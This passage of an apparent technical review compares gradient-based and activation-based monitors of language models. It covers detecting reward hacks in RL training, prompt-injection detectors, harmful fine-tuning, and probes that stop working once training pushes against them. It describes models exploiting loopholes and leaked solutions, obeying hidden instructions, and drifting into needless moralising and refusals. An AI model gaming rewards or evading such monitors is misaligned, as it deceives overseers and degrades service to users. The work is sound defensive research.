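The comparison favours GRIFT in one respect, because GPT-5.3 labelled its clusters while Qwen2.5 read the reasoning, using the 72-billion-parameter version for mathematics and logic and the 32-billion version for code. A stronger reader might have closed part of the gap. Clustering still has a practical advantage, since running a stronger model on every answer would cost far more than labelling 32 answers.

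The F1 scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how common hacks were. By the 30th step of the logic run, 78% of the correct answers were hacks. The paper doesn't state which class is positive, but if it is hacks, a detector that flagged every answer would score 0.88 at that point, higher than GRIFT's score. AUROC would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on how common hacks are.

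For mathematics at step 10, 82% of the answers in the honest cluster were honest, compared with 34% in the hacking cluster. For code, only 55% to 59% of the answers in the honest cluster were honest, although GPT-5.3 had approved at least 94% of the 16 answers nearest the cluster's centre. Answers near the centre may be honest more often than the rest, and GPT-5.3 may also have missed hacks. In either case, its approval of those 16 answers doesn't show that the whole cluster is honest.

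GRIFT also stops working when most answers are hacks. On mathematics, its F1 fell to 0.16 at step 20, when 92% of the answers were hacks. K-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks between the clusters instead of isolating the few honest answers. On logic, a third group of fingerprints had appeared by step 25, and two clusters could not represent three groups.

A developer should therefore start running GRIFT early in training and repeat it often. Adding known honest answers to the batch might keep the clusters balanced later in training, but this is untested. TRACE does well when hacking is widespread, so the two methods may complement each other.

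### Gradients against hidden states

GRIFT's developers also checked whether activations, which they call hidden representations, would work as well as gradients. For the mathematics task, they clustered activations from the same five layers and labelled the clusters the same way. They also clustered text embeddings and trained a linear classifier on the activations of labelled examples.

| Training step | GRIFT | Activations, clustered | Text embeddings, clustered | Activations, linear classifier |
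|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

With the same clustering method, gradients were 0.06 to 0.12 ahead until step 20, which suggests that they separated hacks from honest answers more clearly in this case. Simple features of the text don't seem to explain the advantage, since hacks and honest answers had similar average lengths and similar gradient lengths.

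The classifier's result is much less convincing as evidence against activations. Assigning a point to the nearer of two centres is a linear rule, so a linear classifier could have used the rule that scored 0.65 on those activations. The classifier had labels to learn from, so its score of 0.49 was probably due to too little data or poor training. This experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that a well-tuned activation probe would match or beat GRIFT.

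### Filtering out hacks before further training

Wang and colleagues then used GRIFT to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers to the training problems and kept those with correct final results. They filtered these answers with GRIFT, with TRACE or at random, and fine-tuned the model on what was left. The table gives the share of test problems that the resulting models solved honestly or, for logic, answered correctly.

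| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without loopholes | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with loopholes, no filter | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

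On mathematics, filtering with GRIFT closed about a third of the gap between the checkpoint and clean training. Of the answers it kept, 88% passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE. But most of the benefit came from stopping early, since the model that continued training with no filter solved only 5.7% of problems without exploiting the loophole. If a developer can find and remove the loophole, doing so is clearly better.

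The differences between filters are small given the size of the tests. The mathematics test had 440 problems, and GRIFT led random selection by about 22 problems and TRACE by about nine. On the 230 logic questions, it led TRACE by seven. Wang and colleagues give one result per method and don't report the variation between training runs, so the lead over TRACE on these two tasks could be due to chance.

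The code results are stronger. Fine-tuning on GRIFT's selection improved the model over its starting checkpoint, while fine-tuning on TRACE's selection or a random one made it worse. When the prompts contained the solution, the share of correct answers fell from 49.5% to 32.8% with GRIFT's selection but rose to 67.2% with TRACE's. This suggests the model trained on GRIFT's selection relied less on the leaked solutions. Repeating the filter over many rounds could still favour whichever hacks it fails to catch.

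## Choosing between updates and activations

A gradient detector is worth its extra computation only if it outperforms a detector that uses activations, which the model computes anyway. In most direct comparisons, activation detectors recognise what is in an input at least as well as gradient detectors. Updates are more useful for working out what a model would learn from the input, or how to change the model.

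### The same information in another form

The weights, the input and the target determine the gradient. Backpropagation only combines them with the activations from the forward pass, so it adds no new information. By the data processing inequality, no computation on data can increase the information the data contain about something else. A detector with unlimited examples and computing power would therefore gain nothing from the update if it already had the weights, the input and the target.

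Real detectors are limited in what they can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information relative to a family of predictors, such as linear classifiers. It is the amount by which seeing the data reduces the lowest average log loss the family can achieve. The paper gives the example of an encrypted message, which in principle reveals as much as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't break the code, so decrypting it creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features computed from data, which add no information but can make the existing information easier to use.

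A logistic model with a single weight shows how a gradient can do this. If the weight is 0, the model gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 for every input, and the gradient is (0.5 − label) × input.

| Input | Label | Gradient | Would a training step raise the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| −1 | 0 | −0.5 | Yes |

Suppose a monitor has to predict the last column, and the four cases are equally common. A logistic regression on the input and the label can't get a lower log loss than guessing, because neither one predicts the answer by itself and a weighted sum can't capture how they combine. They therefore give it zero bits of usable information. The same kind of classifier can get every case right from the gradient, which provides one bit. A small neural network could also learn the rule from the input and label, but it would probably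 need more examples.

The gradient helps in this case because it multiplies the error by the activation. This matters most when the target varies, because the same activations can then produce opposite updates. If the target is always "Sure", the gradient depends only on the prompt, and a flexible enough probe could learn any information in the gradient. The error signal also summarises how all the later layers respond, so a fair comparison should give the probe activations from several layers.

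### A gradient score that didn't need a gradient

GradNorm, a method for detecting images unlike a classifier's training data, shows why it is worth checking where a gradient score gets its accuracy. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) introduced it in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It measures the size of the last layer's gradient when the target gives every class equal probability. Familiar images tend to have larger gradients, because the classifier's predictions for them are confident and it would have to change more to match that target.

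Huang and colleagues also showed that the score is a product of two simpler quantities. With C classes and the usual probabilities,

score = (sum of the absolute activations entering the last layer) × (sum over classes of |1/C − probability|)

Suppose there are three classes and the absolute activations add up to 10. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the second factor is 1.13 and the score is 11.3. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the second factor is 0.13 and the score is 1.3. Both factors are available after a forward pass.

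*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) compared seven gradient scores with GradNorm's output factor, which uses no gradient, on six pairings of three small image datasets. The output factor had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.906 for GradNorm itself and 0.926 for the best gradient score. The gradient brought no visible benefit, but these differences are smaller than the variation between pairings, so they don't show that the output factor is better. Anyone proposing a gradient score should test its factors separately.

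### Turning an influence score into an activation score

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues show in *Concept Influence* how a few simplifications turn an influence score into an activation score. They start with a direction v in one layer's activations that represents a concept. This direction can come from a linear probe, or it can be a persona vector, which is associated with a character trait such as sycophancy. They measure the behaviour of interest as the dot product of v with the layer's activation a′ on a test prompt. Ordinary influence scores instead use the loss on a particular reply, so they can favour training examples that merely share the reply's wording.

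For a training example z, the full score is

influence = −(gradient of v · a′) · H⁻¹(gradient of the loss on z)

The paper omits the minus sign. With the minus sign, a positive score means that learning z would strengthen the concept. In the table, e is the derivative of the loss on z with respect to the chosen layer's activation, and the matrix M describes how changing z's activation during training would change the test prompt's activation.

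| Simplification | Remaining score | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the Hessian with the identity | −v · Me | How strongly the rest of the training data resists each change |
| Replace M with the identity | −v · e | The test prompt, and how far learning carries over to it |
| Replace −e with a difference in activations | v · (activation for the training reply − activation for the model's own reply) | How the later layers shape the error, and how large it is |
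| Leave out the model's own reply | v · (activation for the training reply) | What the model already does |

If training changes only the linear layer that produces these activations, M is the identity multiplied by the dot product of the layer's inputs on the training example and the test prompt. Replacing M with the identity therefore treats every training example as equally similar to the test prompt.

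The step from gradients to activation differences is a heuristic. Kowal and colleagues reason that when the gradient is large, the activations for the two replies also differ greatly. But the error signal depends on what the later layers need to produce the target, so it may not point towards the activations of the training reply. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed the same score in 2025 for persona vectors.

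The last simplification can change the ranking. Suppose v represents flattery. One training reply has a projection of 5 on v, and the model's own reply to the same prompt has 4.8. A second training reply has a projection of 3, and the model's own reply has 0. Plain projection ranks the first training reply higher, although the model already flatters almost as much on that prompt. The activation differences are 0.2 and 3, which rank the second reply higher because it would teach the model to flatter where it currently doesn't.

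### How well the simplified scores filter data

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of the examples in each dataset were good. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, removed the examples at one end of a ranking, and retrained. A language model then rated the replies for "evil" and sycophancy.

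For the evil trait in Qwen, the full Concept Influence score filtered best on all four datasets. Activation scores did better than ordinary influence functions when the training data were close to the trait, as with medical advice and opinions. On the mathematics data, plain projection sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations may not point in the evil direction even if training on it makes the model worse.

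However, gradients did not consistently do better than activations. For sycophancy in Qwen, the activation difference was best on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse for both traits than the methods based on concept directions. Since Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients, Concept Influence's advantage comes from the concept direction. A developer who has a good direction may already have most of the benefit.

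| Score | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Activation difference | 142 seconds |
| Plain projection | 57 seconds |

The times for the two gradient methods exclude estimating the inverse Hessian. The activation difference takes longer than plain projection because the model has to generate its own reply to every training prompt. Both activation scores run on the original model, so a developer can use them before any fine-tuning. The gradient scores used replies from the fine-tuned model, so they have the same limitation as the EK-FAC scores for bad advice.

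Plain projection also did well on ordinary data. Fine-tuning Qwen2 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic, raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score (out of 100) from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that plain projection ranked safest gave the same benchmark score with an evil score of 0.8. The safety gain is small in absolute terms because the full dataset did little harm.

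Activations have also done better than gradients at choosing data for a particular task. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared LESS with RDS+. RDS+ averages a text's last-layer activations, weighting tokens by position, and ranks texts by cosine similarity to examples of the target task. Each method chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000. Across seven tasks, models trained on the RDS+ selection averaged 46.4, compared with 44.2 for LESS and 42.2 for a random selection balanced across sources. Most of the gap between RDS+ and LESS came from code, where RDS+ led by 31.8 to 19.6. LESS led on two tasks, multilingual questions (57.5 to 52.3) and mathematics (21.5 to 20.9). Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap on mathematics may be noise.

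With a pool of 5.8 million examples, the RDS+ average rose to 50.5. Ivison and colleagues could not run LESS on that pool because computing gradients three times for every example would have taken too much compute.

### Hidden instructions in documents

Comparisons are most informative when both signals come from the same layer and feed the same kind of classifier. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It aims to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document a model will later read. Its method, InstructDetector, gives the document to Llama 3.1 8B and takes the last token's activation at layer 14 (4,096 numbers). It also computes the gradient of that layer's attention weights with "Sure" as the target and reduces it to 400,000 numbers. A small neural network, trained on only 200 documents,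 classifies the activation and gradient together.

The training documents were Wikipedia articles, half of them with an inserted instruction from the LaMini dataset. The tests also used news articles and attack instructions from BIPIA, a prompt-injection benchmark. Each row of the table shows accuracy on 2,000 documents.

| Test set | Activations only | Gradients only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia with LaMini (same as training) | 99.30% | 99.00% | 99.60% |
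| News with LaMini | 96.95% | 97.25% | 98.35% |
| Wikipedia with BIPIA | 99.20% | 99.20% | 99.45% |
| News with BIPIA | 96.20% | 96.25% | 96.90% |

Results from activations alone and gradients alone never differ by more than six documents in 2,000. Using both removes between five and 28 of the errors made with activations alone. The gain appears in every row, but Wen and colleagues give one result per set-up, so part of it may be luck in training. Adding activations from a second layer instead of the gradient would show whether the improvement requires a backward pass.

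The choice of activation baseline made a much bigger difference. TaskTracker, an existing detector that compares activations before and after the model reads the document, scored 89.45% on news with BIPIA. Compared with TaskTracker alone, gradients would seem to be nearly seven points better. This is a reason to be cautious about two results that favour gradients. Wang and colleagues found that clustered gradients usually separated reward hacks better than clustered activations did, and loss traces beat four activation-based detectors on language-model backdoors.

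### Recognising a concept and changing it

In September 2026, Drechsel and Herbold published a broader comparison of 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They built a direction for each concept from activations, from gradients with respect to activations, or from gradients with respect to parameters. The simplest version averages the difference between matched examples, such as the same sentence continuing with "he" or "she". They used each direction to detect the concept and to change the model's behaviour.

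The detection score is the lowest of up to four measures, including the AUROC against neutral text and against competing concepts, so strong results on some measures can't make up for a weak result on another. The intervention score is the average change in the target word's probability when the researchers strengthen or weaken the concept. They limited the size of each intervention to keep the model's general language ability almost intact.

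The table shows averages over the eight tasks for which Drechsel and Herbold also tested a logistic probe. Detection is out of 100, and intervention is in percentage points.

| Direction | Qwen3.5 2B, detection | Qwen3.5 2B, intervention | Mistral 7B, detection | Mistral 7B, intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation difference | 95.9 | 5.7 | 96.2 | 11.0 |
| Average activation-gradient difference | 87.0 | 16.8 | 91.8 | 21.2 |
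| Average parameter-gradient difference | 93.4 | 17.4 | 92.6 | 18.7 |
| Logistic probe on activations | 98.9 | 0.9 | 99.1 | 10.9 |

The probe detects concepts best but has hardly any effect on Qwen. A direction can separate two kinds of input even if the model doesn't use it to choose its output. Gradients measure the effect on the output directly, which is probably why they work better for intervention. In one task, a sentence says that Carl and Maria left a building and that Carl gave a fridge to someone, and the model has to supply "Maria". In Mistral, the activation direction changed the probability of the right name by 0.6 points, and the parameter-gradient direction changed it by 42.3 points.

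The advantage of activations at detection is less general. In Mistral, parameter gradients scored 58.7 at identifying languages, compared with 91.4 for activations. On the other seven tasks, parameter gradients averaged slightly higher, at 97.4 compared with 96.9.

The methods also read different positions. The activations before "he" or "she" are the same whichever word follows, so Drechsel and Herbold include the word in the input and read the activations at its position. The gradient methods read the position before the word and use the word only as the target. The results therefore apply more to a monitor that checks existing text than to one that has to predict what a model will write.

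Position may also explain part of the gradients' advantage at intervention, because a change has to take effect before the model produces the word. Drechsel and Herbold checked this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses activations as a combination of a few learned features. Choosing features from the earlier position raised the average intervention score from 5.0 to 7.5 points, still well below the scores of the gradient methods.

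### Finding bad fine-tuning from activations

Activations can also reveal what a model has already learned. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning by running the same prompts through a base model and its fine-tuned version. It subtracts one set of activations from the other, uses a sparse autoencoder to remove features related to writing style, and measures the size of what is left. It then averages this size over 10 to 30 prompts and compares the average with that of a harmless fine-tune.

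In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 when 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained harmful medical advice. A method that exaggerates the difference between the two models' outputs detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens didn't trigger CANARY.

The abstract claims perfect detection at 1% across four models, but the detailed results don't support this. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 had an AUROC of about 0.82 at 5%. Fine-tuning the Qwen model with rank-4 LoRA also reduced AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86, which matters because LoRA is common.

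Oddly, the gap between clean and contaminated models also hardly grew with the amount of harmful data, from 3.28 standard deviations at 1% to 3.67 at 20%. The score may partly reflect some other difference between the training runs.

CANARY shows that a defender with the base model and a clean reference may not need gradients to notice a problem. It has no gradient baseline, so it doesn't show that activations are better than updates for this. It also can't identify the training examples responsible, and an influence score is more suitable for that task.

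### A decision guide

The table suggests where to start, based on these comparisons and the earlier results.

| Question | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does this text contain a known concept or a hidden instruction? | An activation probe | It is about as accurate and needs no backward pass |
| Which examples resemble a target task? | Activation similarity | It did better than LESS on average and works on much larger pools |
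| Has someone fine-tuned this model on harmful data? | Activation differences from the base model | They need only forward passes, but LoRA can weaken the signal |
| Which examples caused a trait that they don't visibly show? | Influence scores | Projection can miss examples that look unrelated to the trait |
| What would the model learn from this input with one label instead of another? | The update for each label | Activations before the label are the same for both |
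| How could someone strengthen or suppress this behaviour? | A gradient direction | It usually changes the output more |
| Did a normal-looking answer come from an unusual mechanism? | An activation detector, then loss traces | Loss traces did better on some backdoors but take far longer |

Running an activation probe before the gradient detector saves most of the computation if the probe rarely misses harmful prompts that the gradient detector could catch. Suppose a million prompts include 1,000 harmful ones. A probe with a loose threshold forwards 95% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, 50,900 in total. The gradient detector then flags 90% of the harmful prompts it receives and 2% of the harmless ones.

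| | Gradient detector on every prompt | Probe first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that need a gradient | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |
| Harmful prompts caught | 900 | 855 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 999 |

The two-stage monitor misses 45 more harmful prompts but computes about 5% as many gradients and raises far fewer false alarms. The estimate for false alarms is optimistic because it assumes the detectors make independent mistakes. Both use signals from the same model, so a harmless prompt that triggers one is more likely to trigger the other.

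Screening first with the detector that needs less compute is a poor choice when that detector systematically misses some harmful examples. If a developer used plain projection to decide which mathematics examples deserve an influence score, the harmful ones might never be scored. Computing every gradient is safer for a dataset of a few thousand examples. It is also safer during training, where the backward pass happens anyway and recording gradients adds relatively little computation.

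## Testing an update-based monitor before relying on it

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on datasets they built for the purpose. A developer who wants to rely on one needs to know how well it would work on real inputs. The five checks below are in order, because failing an early one makes the later ones pointless. For example, choosing a threshold carefully doesn't help if the monitor only measures prompt length.

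### What the label means

Two monitors can have the same AUROC and detect different things. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested five detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. All five use activations or attention (how much the model draws on each earlier token) rather than gradients, but the lesson about labels applies equally to update-based monitors.

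The researchers ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models and had a language model judge whether each reply followed the hidden instruction. They then compared successful and unsuccessful attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3.6, which has 35 billion parameters:

| Detector | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
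| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.794 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.811 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.793 |

Attention Tracker and PIShield have similar scores in the last column, but they differ in which attacks they detect best. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention shifts away from the user's own instruction, is much better at finding attacks that worked, while PIShield, a classifier trained to separate prompts with injections from clean ones, is much better at finding attacks that failed. Both detectors showed the same pattern on the second model, Gemma 4. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection may be easy for a model to both recognise and reject.

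The Gemma results are harder to interpret than the Qwen ones. To get enough successful attacks, the researchers rewrote some failed ones by adding a sentence that told the model to obey the hidden instruction. The rewritten attacks make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks but only 53 of Qwen's 800, so on Gemma a detector could partly be reacting to the added sentence.

The right label for testing a monitor depends on the monitor's job. Someone cleaning a document collection wants to find every injection, while someone supervising an agent mostly wants to know when an attack has taken control. A developer should therefore write the label as a full sentence, such as "the model followed the hidden instruction", and report results separately for cases where the attack is present but fails.

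The choice of target can settle this question unintentionally. For example, a gradient detector that uses the fixed reply "Sure" as its target can at best predict whether an attack will succeed. GRIFT's logic test counted lucky guesses as hacks, so labels for reward hacking need the same care.

### Whether something simpler explains the score

A monitor can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a linear activation probe to detect attack banners pasted onto web page screenshots. They then replaced the banners' text, keeping the page, position, font and colour the same.

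| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean pages | AUROC of attack banners against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe could not distinguish an attack from gibberish, so most of its near-perfect score came from detecting a banner with writing on it. The 0.718 score may reflect some sensitivity to meaning, but there were only 20 test cases and five harmless instructions.

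The same study tested attacks hidden in a page's text. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 for one kind and 0.771 for another, while a classifier given four simple numbers, including prompt length, scored 1.000 on both. One of the four was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean prompt and positive for every attack. A deployed monitor wouldn't have that number, so the perfect score is due to a flaw in the test set and doesn't show that the classifier is a useful detector. The attacks got lower probe scores than harmless inserted text of roughly the same length more than half the time.

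Matched controls catch the shortcuts a developer thinks of, and testing on datasets left out of training can catch others. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained activation probes on 18 datasets of malicious and ordinary prompts. With the usual random split, the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

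A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Since many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, a prompt's source often revealed its label. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because it was also large for datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Reweighting the data and removing the directions that identified datasets did not close the gap.

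A gradient-based monitor can also rely on shortcuts, and text length is the best documented. Longer answers tend to have smaller gradients, which is why *LESS* uses cosine similarity. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) finds that gradient size falls roughly in proportion to 1/log(number of tokens), and *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) finds the same tendency throughout a fine-tuning run. Normalising may not remove the effect. In *TRIM* (2025), the mathematics examples that LESS selected averaged 323 tokens, compared with 446 for the paper's own method.

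Gradients also share a lot of structure unrelated to the property of interest. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for long worked solutions to mathematics problems. The compressed gradients could vary in thousands of directions, but 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation. The direction with the most variation was strongly correlated with gradient length (0.86), and the second with solution length (0.66). Neither had much to do with the type of problem.

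A shared gradient component can make otherwise opposite updates look alike. Suppose the average gradient in a pool is (10, 0), and two inputs have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98. After subtracting the average, the gradients are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine similarity is −1. *LESSER* (2026) centres batch gradients this way because the raw cosine mostly reflected a direction common to typical batches.

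Lee and colleagues subtracted the average and removed the 50 largest directions, then tested whether a ranking of the pool revealed which of five benchmarks had supplied the reference examples. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 56% for rankings based only on the 50 largest directions and 20% for guessing. However, the removed directions can contain useful information, so a developer should compare the monitor with and without them.

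Their results also show why every comparison should include a trivial baseline, since a method can appear to do well just by favouring long texts. Fine-tuning on the longest solutions gave an average of 58.7 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0 for LESS and 60.7 for DeGMatch. The longest solutions contained about twice as many tokens as the LESS selection, and each method had a single training seed, so this doesn't prove that length is the better criterion.

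For an update-based monitor, the equivalent baseline is a small classifier that uses only the input's length, the loss, the gradient's norm and the template. If it performs as well as the monitor, the gradient's direction has added nothing. Wang and colleagues compared the averages of such features one at a time for GRIFT, which is a weaker check because a combination of features could still separate the two groups.

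### Setting the threshold for rare events

Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous, and a monitor catches 90% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal inputs. A million inputs contain 100 anomalies and 999,900 normal inputs, so the monitor raises 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags are correct, which the AUROC does not show.

| False alarms on normal inputs | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
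|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Even the banner probe with an AUROC of 0.998 would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. At the threshold where it caught 95% of attacks, it flagged 0.5% of clean pages. If 1 page in 10,000 contained an attack, that would mean 95 true flags and about 5,000 false ones per million pages. The 0.5% is a rough estimate because it represents one false alarm among about 200 clean test pages.

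A small test set can't confirm a low false-alarm rate. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n normal inputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 normal inputs with no false alarms.

A developer can set the monitor's threshold by how many flags people can review. If they can read 100 a day and the system receives a million inputs a day, the threshold should flag the top 0.01%. The developer can find that threshold from unlabelled traffic, then measure how many labelled anomalies the monitor catches. If it catches too few, it needs a second stage or a better signal, because lowering the threshold would produce more flags than people can review.

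The threshold and the final score should come from different data, which wasn't the case for some of the image results for loss traces. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for Google's activation probes, in which the validation and test sets come from different distributions and both differ from the training data. They include traffic from a Google product that didn't supply the training data. The data also include long conversations that resemble a gradual attack but never turn malicious. A monitor that has seen only obviously harmless examples could easily flag these.

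### A diagnostic or a monitor

Some methods work well only because the researcher has information that a monitor wouldn't have. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why rewording a question can make a language model get it wrong. They ran the model on the original and reworded questions and compared its activations. Three quantities predicted which rewordings would cause an error: how strongly the model preferred the right answer to the original question, how much its activations changed, and how much that change grew over a few layers. The AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B.

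These methods need the original question, the rewording and the correct answer. A monitor usually receives only one prompt, without the other wording or the correct answer. If it had the correct answer, it wouldn't need to predict an error.

Storing reference activations for later use may not work either. The researchers could repair some errors by replacing part of the model's activations with values from the original question. When they reordered the answer options but reused the old values, the model picked the letter that had been correct before the reordering in 25% of cases, compared with 0.5% without intervention. The old values caused a much larger change than the usual repair, which may explain part of the effect.

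The paper also reports 89% accuracy in an experiment where the model received a hint that its written reasoning didn't acknowledge. Hu and colleagues used a gradient to predict whether a particular change to the activations would make a target answer more or less likely, and got the direction right for 73 of 82 questions. The 89% is not a detection rate, because all 82 questions came from a set already selected for unacknowledged hints, so the test had no negative cases. Always predicting "less likely" would have been right for 55 of the questions. Hu and colleagues also chose this measure after their original hypothesis about the average effect had failed.

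Hu and colleagues describe their methods as diagnostics. They write that a monitor needs a defined target, suitable negative cases, a threshold and error rates measured under realistic access. A retraining test doesn't provide these either. It can confirm that an influence score identifies real causes, but it doesn't show how often the score would flag a harmless input.

A developer can check when a method can be used by listing everything it needs and when each item becomes available. A method that needs the model's reply can't block that reply before the model writes it. One that compares test inputs with each other needs a batch of them, and one that needs a clean version of each input is better suited to investigating after something has gone wrong.

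### What happens when the score enters training

Training a model to get better scores from a working monitor can break the monitor while leaving the behaviour detectable by other means. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) measured this effect on activation probes in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. In one experiment, they used a probe's harmfulness score to train two language models to give fewer harmful answers. In another, a model had to solve number puzzles without opening a forbidden file that contained the target number.

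| | Harmful answers, AUROC | Forbidden file, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Original probe, score used only as a reward | 0.84–0.86 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Original probe, gradients pass through the score | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57 |
| New probe fitted after that training | 0.84–0.86 | 0.97–0.98 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5.

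The difference arises because a reward only changes which replies the model tends to produce. If gradients also pass through the probe, training can lower the score of the same reply by changing its activations. Suppose a probe uses only the first number of an activation, and a harmful reply has the activation (3, 1). If training changes this to (1, 3), the score falls from 3 to 1, but the reply is as harmful as before. A new probe could be trained to use the second number.

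With longer training, one model's original probe fell to an AUROC of 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A new probe still scored at least 0.83. Moving the original probe to another layer would not have solved the problem, because original probes lost accuracy from about the sixth layer onwards. The harmfulness results come from one run per setting, but the puzzle experiment, which used three, showed the same pattern.

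Using the score only as a reward also has problems. After long training, the models began to produce moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but didn't help the user. A monitor can therefore remain accurate while the model gets worse.

No comparable measurement for gradient scores appears to have been published as of early December 2026. The closest case is GRIFT's use as a filter, but Wang and colleagues tested the resulting models' task performance, not whether GRIFT could still find hacks in them. Filtering is also closer to using the score as a reward than to training directly against it, because it changes which replies the model learns from without sending gradients through the score. Training directly against a gradient score is possible, but it takes extra computation because it requires differentiating a gradient.

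Gradient scores may still drift, for three reasons. Weight gradients are computed from activations, so a change that causes errors in an activation probe may also cause errors in a gradient detector. Training on approved replies makes the model more confident in them, which shrinks their gradients. Finally, reference gradients computed before training are out of date afterward because the model's weights have changed.

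A developer who trains on a score should keep a labelled test set out of training and run both the original monitor and a newly fitted one on it after every training stage. If only the original has got worse, the new one can replace it. If both have got worse, a linear detector may no longer be enough. In an image experiment by Fel and colleagues, a nonlinear probe could still recover a concept (AUROC 0.84) after it was removed from the average activations, because it remained in the way activations varied together. A second monitor that uses a different signal and never influences training is also worth keeping. These checks don't cover inputs or training data deliberately crafted to fool the monitor, which require separate adversarial testing.
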